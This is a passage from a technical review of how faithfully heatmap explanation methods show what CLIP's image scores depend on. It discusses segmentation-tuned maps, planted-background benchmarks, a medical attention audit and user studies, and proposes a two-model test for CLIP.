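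This is the best evidence for a trade of faithfulness for plausibility, and it is consistent with how Grad-ECLIP computes its score. The spatial weight is the only part of the score that differs between patches according to where the class token attends. Without it, a patch with suitable content is highlighted whether or not the class token attends much to it.

Removing the spatial weights from Grad-ECLIP raises mask IoU and lowers faithfulness, but the higher IoU doesn't amount to a general gain in plausibility. The version without the weights does worse on average precision and in both versions of the pointing game, so it separates the object from the background less well overall. Many people would probably find the original map more convincing too.

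Mask IoU also doesn't seem to be a direct guide to faithfulness in either direction. Grad-ECLIP without spatial weights has almost the same mask IoU as CLIP Surgery (0.331 against 0.347), but a much higher ImageNet IMD.

### What segmentation papers report

Later methods kept changing CLIP's attention to get better masks. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) traces this work from MaskCLIP to methods that compare values, queries or keys with themselves. It says these methods are meant to improve CLIP's ability to segment images.

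The published comparisons reflect that purpose. Li and colleagues did not run deletion or insertion tests on CLIP Surgery, so its scores on them come from Zhao and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method. The main results for SCLIP and ClearCLIP are mIoU on eight segmentation benchmarks. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, 2025) strengthens selected attention heads and replaces abnormal tokens. It also bases its claim of state-of-the-art performance on eight such benchmarks. *Refining Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Regional Semantics and Visual Prototypes* (2026) also compares methods by mIoU. One version of its method trains a separate segmentation network on the masks it gets from CLIP, so the final maps no longer come from CLIP's image encoder.

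The experiments in *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation: An Explainability Perspective* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) report only mIoU, computation, parameter count and speed, so they don't show whether the paper's method, RF-CLIP, raised or lowered faithfulness. With ViT-B/16, RF-CLIP averages 44.2% mIoU over eight benchmarks, compared with 37.2% for CLIP Surgery and 13.8% for unmodified CLIP.

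The question matters for RF-CLIP because it redirects the network's attention to the foreground. It identifies "distraction tokens", which have very large values in a few fixed channels and are similar to the outlier tokens that Darcet and colleagues studied. It also divides the patches into foreground and background by how similar their keys are. In each layer, it then moves 70% of the attention that the distraction tokens receive to the foreground. A network altered this way will tend to produce maps of the foreground, whatever the original network relied on.

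Calling the tokens a distraction also judges them by their effect on segmentation. Li, Lu and colleagues blocked them in every layer of a simpler method, and mIoU on one benchmark fell from 58.1% to 3.5%. Replacing each token with the average of its neighbours instead raised mIoU slightly above the original score, to 59.3%. The network evidently needs something at those positions, much as Jiang and colleagues found that CLIP needs its outliers but still works with a constant in their place.

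A segmentation method only has to find objects, so none of this is a fault until someone uses its maps to explain CLIP's decisions. As a modest check, papers on methods that alter the ordinary path could report whether the altered network still gives the same CLIP scores. CLIP Surgery passes this check trivially because it leaves that path unchanged, but this doesn't show that its map explains the scores.

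A faithfulness benchmark can also favour maps that highlight objects. Sakib and colleagues delete pixels inside the target region, and also delete the hottest pixels outside it. They count any change in the network's confidence from the outside deletions as "leakage", and divide it by the effect of the inside deletions. Like overlap with masks, this penalises a map that correctly highlights context the network uses. A map that highlights irrelevant sky shows no leakage, because deleting the sky doesn't change the network's confidence.

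Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that needs no masks or deleted pixels, in which 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher for a photograph. Participants were right 67.6% of the time without explanations and 80.0% of the time with Grad-ECLIP maps. Everyone guessed without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The reported p-value of 0.032 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.066. The same test could still be used to compare Grad-ECLIP with segmentation-tuned maps. If tidy maps lead people to think the score depended on the object when it depended on the background, their guesses should get worse.

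### When better overlap costs faithfulness

Whether a fix reduces faithfulness depends on what it removes from the map. Removing the last layer's patch residuals need not reduce it. Removing scattered noise can improve both faithfulness and plausibility scores when CLIP relies mainly on the object, which probably explains much of CLIP Surgery's good result on ImageNet. Spreading heat evenly over an object reduces faithfulness when CLIP relies on one part of it. Discarding information about where the class token attends also reduces faithfulness, as in the Grad-ECLIP ablation. CLIP Surgery's caption results suggest that the loss is larger when the text describes a scene instead of naming one object, though no one has yet isolated the cause.

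Heatmaps can be plausible without sacrificing faithfulness. Agarwal and colleagues describe CCI's maps as coherent and aligned with the object, and the maps also have the best deletion and insertion scores in their comparison of CLIP methods. CCI highlights the whole animal for a slug and the digits for a digital clock, but the water for a water ouzel. Its maps look right only when CLIP relies on the object, because CCI computes the heat from changes in CLIP's score.

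A method tuned on object masks would lose points for highlighting the water. Its average IMD on ImageNet might hardly show the difference, because water ouzels are only one of 1,000 categories.

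## Tests in which the right answer is known

Suppose a heatmap for "horse" highlights the field. To tell whether the map is right, we need some other way of knowing how much the field affected the score. Researchers can get this by training one model that has to use the background and another that gains nothing from it. A good heatmap method should highlight the background for the first model but not for the second. Both models are needed because a method that always highlights the background would pass a test on the first alone.

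Most tests of this kind use ordinary image classifiers, and the work on CLIP has borrowed only parts of the design.

### Objects pasted on scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects from ten categories, such as dogs and backpacks, onto scenes from ten others, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene, for a total of 100,000 pictures. They trained two ResNet-50 classifiers on these pictures, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. To check what each classifier used, they removed one part of the picture at a time:

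| Test pictures | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the object classifier needs the object and the scene classifier needs the scene.

Yang and Kim then measured how much more heat the object received in the object classifier's map than in the scene classifier's. A method can't do well on this measure just by giving the object little heat in every map. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the heatmap methods.

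In a finer test, they trained ten scene classifiers. They pasted a dog into every picture from one scene category for the first classifier, from two categories for the second, and up to all ten for the last. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests is a strong clue to the scene, but the clue weakens as more categories include the dog and is useless once all ten do. The heat that Grad-CAM gave the dog closely followed how much accuracy each classifier lost when they removed the dog. Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's edges in every case and hardly changed across the classifiers, much as it had hardly changed for networks with random weights.

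Grad-CAM's success on these convolutional classifiers doesn't carry over to CLIP's vision transformers, on which it did badly in deletion and insertion tests.

A version of this test for CLIP should also use the same text for both models. In the original design, the two classifiers predict different labels, so one map explains "dog" and the other explains "bedroom". If the texts given to CLIP differed in the same way, a method could pass by finding whatever the text names, even if it revealed nothing about how CLIP computed the score.

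### Planted backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs on images that showed all the birds against the sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. The classifier was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals. A faithful map for "bird" should therefore highlight the sky.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 methods with a mask that covered only the background, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) scored below 0.1. Those two scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98, against a second mask, which was weighted by the heat on the same background without an animal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods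 can identify the planted background. This seems right for most of the methods, but for the SmoothGrad variants it depends on the choice of mask.

The 97% accuracy shows that the classifier could rely on the background alone, but it may have used the animals too. A mask that allows no heat on the animals may therefore be too strict. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) built a similar model with a planted background and found that methods disagreed about it. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, highlighted both the object and the sky, while a related method marked the sky as the important feature.

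Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also tested whether methods raise false alarms. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For some models, they added a cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one category. They then added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other categories and counted how often its answer switched to the cue's category. A model counted as relying on the cue if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if less than 10%.

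The table shows how closely each method's maps matched a mask of the tag, both for models that relied on the tag and for normal models shown the same kind of tagged image.

| Heatmap | Hand X-rays, model uses tag | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
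| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided Backpropagation's maps matched the tag best when the model used it, but also when the model ignored it, so results from models that use the tag are not enough to choose a method. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal model than for the model that relied on it. These methods seem to highlight the tag partly because it is a conspicuous object with sharp edges.

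Another of their cues, a blurred background, is closer to the CLIP dispute because it affects the scenery and has no edges of its own. None of the four methods reliably detected it. If CLIP heatmaps share this weakness, they might show a distinctive background object, such as a saddle, but miss a diffuse influence, such as grass. The four methods differ from those people usually use on CLIP, though, so this result is only a reason to include diffuse backgrounds in a CLIP test.

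### When a model combines several clues

A model can rely on more than one region. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) gives the example of a model that detects a baseball bat from the hitter and the glove. A faithful map for this model would highlight the hitter and the glove instead of the bat, and would therefore fail the pointing game.

To test such cases, Kim and colleagues made small black images containing a letter, a large box and a small box in random positions, with some of the three missing from some images. They trained networks to follow seven rules. The simplest rule is to answer "yes" if the large box is present. Another is to answer "yes" only if both boxes are present. In the most complicated rules, one object determines which of the others matters. For example, the answer depends on the letter when the small box is present, and on the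 large box otherwise. They checked every combination of objects to make sure that each network had learned its rule.

A map passed if more than half of its heat fell on the objects that mattered. Under the simple rules, most methods passed on average. Under the complex rules, average scores were mostly below one half, and only one method passed for every combination of objects, which it did under only one rule. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user couldn't have worked out which rule the network followed. Replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums made the results worse.

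Kim and colleagues measured success as the share of heat inside a region, much as the energy version of the pointing game does. But their region came from a verified rule, not from the name of the object. Overlap is therefore a good measure of faithfulness when the mask marks what the model uses.

CLIP probably combines clues from the object and its background. It might recognise a large bird by its shape but depend on the water when the bird is small. A heatmap method that passes a test with one planted background could still fail on pictures where CLIP uses both kinds of clue.

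### Evidence from CLIP and similar models

Two of the studies of CLIP-like models follow up their heatmaps by changing images and measuring the effect. The other examples are illustrations, because nobody separately established what the model used in those pictures.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; journal version *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues examined why CLIP gives two photographs similar image embeddings. Their method, BiLRP, divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each photograph. For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's map highlighted a text logo in the lower left corner, while the maps of two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, highlighted the truck. For photographs of people holding fish, CLIP's map highlighted the faces.

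To check whether logos matter, they then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Inserting a logo into every test image lowered its accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. A conventionally trained network was generally more stable under such changes, so the logo probably did more than cover part of the picture.

This supports the map's general indication that CLIP's embeddings are sensitive to logos. It doesn't confirm the map for that pair of trucks, and it concerns the output of a classifier trained on embeddings, not a CLIP score. *From What to How* found that such classifiers are more prone to misleading cues than text prompts are. In one case, its method showed that a skin-lesion classifier built on CLIP relied on background features, and correcting this made the classifier more robust.

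In *PerceptionCLIP*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2023) add a description of the surroundings to each category's prompt, such as "a photo of a dog, on the grass". They use heatmaps only to illustrate their suggestion that naming the background reduces its influence on the choice of category. In their examples, which include a leopard and a waterbird, Grad-CAM put a larger share of its heat on the animal when the prompts named the correct background than when they named a wrong one or none.

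That may be true, but these few maps aren't enough to establish it. Changing the prompts changes the output that Grad-CAM explains, so both maps could be right, both wrong, or only one right. A better check would be to replace the grass with tarmac and run the model with each set of prompts. If naming the grass reduces its influence, the probability of "dog" should change less when the prompts mention grass.

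Checks like this also need a control text. An and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures, for example by turning them upside down. Adding a correct description of the alteration to the text raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average, while adding a random string of characters raised it by 0.64 points. So more than half of the gain could be unrelated to the meaning of the added words.

Agarwal and colleagues give another example, in which CLIP labelled a photograph of a car in water as a ship. Their CCI map highlighted the water and sky in this photograph, whereas it highlighted the car in a correctly classified one. It is believable that CLIP relied on the background, since water is a good clue to ships, but they chose the example from a few categories on which CLIP did badly and did not report how CLIP labelled the same car on a road. Their supplement also says that CCI blocks attention only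 in the last transformer block, whereas the main paper says it does so in every layer. If the supplement is right, the highlighted water positions could also have carried information from elsewhere in the picture.

They also averaged the background heat over the Waterbirds pictures that CLIP got wrong. The average was 0.164 with CCI and 0.042 with the method of Gandelsman and colleagues, which they take as evidence that CCI is better at finding mistakes caused by the background. This assumes that the background caused these mistakes, but CLIP might instead have confused two similar birds. A method that always highlights scenery would also score high. It would have helped to report the same average for correctly classified pictures and to check whether changing the background corrected each mistake.

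### The medical audit

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested heatmaps for models that answer questions about chest X-rays. Some of these models use image encoders trained similarly to CLIP, but a language model produces the answer, so the findings don't apply directly to CLIP scores. The study is still a useful example because it tests three properties of a heatmap separately.

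One study measured how much of a radiologist's box a model's strongest attention covered in 637 X-rays. For the basic version of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the coverage was 0.037. It was 0.042 when the box was moved elsewhere and 0.052 for a random box far away.

On 643 other examples with more exact masks, no heatmap of a question-answering model had more than 22% of its heat inside the mask.

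Researchers covered each of 256 patches in turn with grey, measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed, and correlated these changes with the model's attention to each patch. The correlation was −0.098 for basic MedGemma and between −0.050 and −0.168 for fine-tuned versions, so the patches that mattered most tended to get slightly less attention.

The patch test also showed that the model used the marked region more than its attention indicated. In basic MedGemma, 14.8% of the measured effect fell inside the radiologist's box, compared with 8.7% of the attention. The model's reliance and the human label agreed better with each other than with the heatmap, as would be expected if CLIP's heatmaps misreport what the model uses.

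Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.137. That correlation means little because the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the patches had almost no effect for a heatmap to explain.

Sadanandan and Behzadan used two X-ray classifiers as controls, to show that a good heatmap would score well on their tests. The published figures only partly support this. The hottest point of one classifier's Grad-CAM map fell inside the mask 37.5% of the time, compared with 39.7% for a fine-tuned MedGemma's map combining attention and gradients. On the insertion test, the same classifier beat a random order by 0.024, which is no larger than the upper limit they give for the effects in the question-answering models. They report no patch correlation for either classifier, so it isn't clear how high a good map would score on that test.

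Hiding one small patch at a time can also miss evidence that is repeated in neighbouring patches. On a second set of X-rays, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, about 0.06. The audit gives good reason not to treat attention maps as faithful, but only weak evidence that they systematically highlight the wrong places.

### Whether heatmaps help people predict CLIP

In a user study by Zhao and colleagues, people correctly guessed CLIP's preferred caption 80.0% of the time with Grad-ECLIP maps and 67.6% of the time without them. This test has a known answer because CLIP's scores determine which caption it prefers, but the scores don't show which pixels led to that preference.

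The study used only ten photographs. Each person judged five without maps and then five with maps, and the average number of correct answers rose from about 3.4 to 4. Zhao and colleagues varied which photographs appeared in which set, so the difference isn't due to easier photographs in the second set. But practice could explain some of the improvement, because the set without maps always came first and participants saw more examples of CLIP's scores before the second set. A second group that judged both sets without maps would have shown how much practice contributed.

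The study also didn't include a plausible but unfaithful map. Participants saw one map per caption, and if a caption mentioned something missing from the photograph, its map might have looked scattered. A method good at finding named objects could give the same hint without showing what CLIP used. Giving some participants maps from a different model would show whether people had learned anything specific to CLIP.

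Studies with planted cues suggest that people often can't tell from heatmaps that a model relies on the wrong thing. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 3 for one that relied on a planted cue. The latter rating was still 3 when participants knew that the model might rely on such a cue. In their 2020 study of 54 people, participants relied mainly on whether the model's answers were correct, even when they had heatmaps.

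Asking people which map they prefer is a weaker test. When Agarwal and colleagues asked 41 people which map best highlighted the features relevant to a category, the participants chose CCI's map in 91.2% of comparisons. This measures plausibility, since they didn't know which features CLIP had used.

### A two-model test for CLIP

A full test could start with two copies of the same CLIP model and one set of pictures of horses and cows pasted onto meadows and beaches, with each animal equally common on each background. Both copies would train on these pictures with the captions "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a cow". The object copy's captions would match the animal, while the context copy's would use "horse" for every meadow and "cow" for every beach, whichever animal was present. The text encoder would stay frozen, so "horse" would have the same embedding in both copies and only the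 image encoder would change.

Before drawing any heatmaps, the researcher would check that the training had worked. These are invented scores for "horse":

| Picture | Object copy | Context copy |
|---|---|---|
| Horse on a meadow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Horse on a beach | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Cow on a meadow | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Cow on a beach | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Swapping the background changes the score by 0.01 in the object copy and by 0.10 in the context copy. Swapping the animal instead changes the score more in the object copy. Both copies give the same score for the same picture of a horse on a meadow and the same text, but they do so for different reasons, so a heatmap method that draws the same map for both can't be showing the reason for the score.

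The researcher would then apply every heatmap method to both copies and calculate the score contrast between the animal and its surroundings.

| How the method behaves | Contrast in the object copy | Contrast in the context copy |
|---|---|---|
| Follows what the score depends on | Positive | Negative |
| Always favours the background | Negative | Negative |
| Always favours the object | Positive | Positive |
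| Ranks regions backwards | Negative | Positive |

Scoring heatmaps against object masks alone would favour a method that always highlights the object. In this test, that method fails on the context copy, and a segmentation-tuned map might too. A method that always highlights the background would also fail if its maps were flipped, because they would then always highlight the object.

Some controls would make the result easier to interpret:

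- Training a second object copy with a different random order of pictures would show how much maps vary when the model's reliance stays the same.
- Testing on new animals and backgrounds would show whether the result depends on the particular pictures used in training.
- A map for an empty text would reveal background highlighting that has nothing to do with "horse".

A negative contrast in the object copy could mean either that the method is wrong or that the network stored information about the horse in the grass tokens. Replacing the contents of those tokens partway through the network would show which explanation is right.

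The two copies are extreme cases, and the original CLIP probably uses both the animal and the scenery. The researcher should therefore also train intermediate copies, with captions that follow the background in a quarter, half or three-quarters of the pictures. A faithful method should give the background steadily more heat as its measured effect grows. Yang and Kim's series of dog pictures worked similarly, and they trained each model on a single graphics processor, so a small CLIP version of this test should be feasible.

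Fine-tuning could also make the copies' internal features easier or harder to explain than the original's, so a method that passed this test could still produce wrong maps for the original CLIP. But a method that failed with only two animals and two backgrounds would be a poor guide to how CLIP uses context in ordinary photographs.
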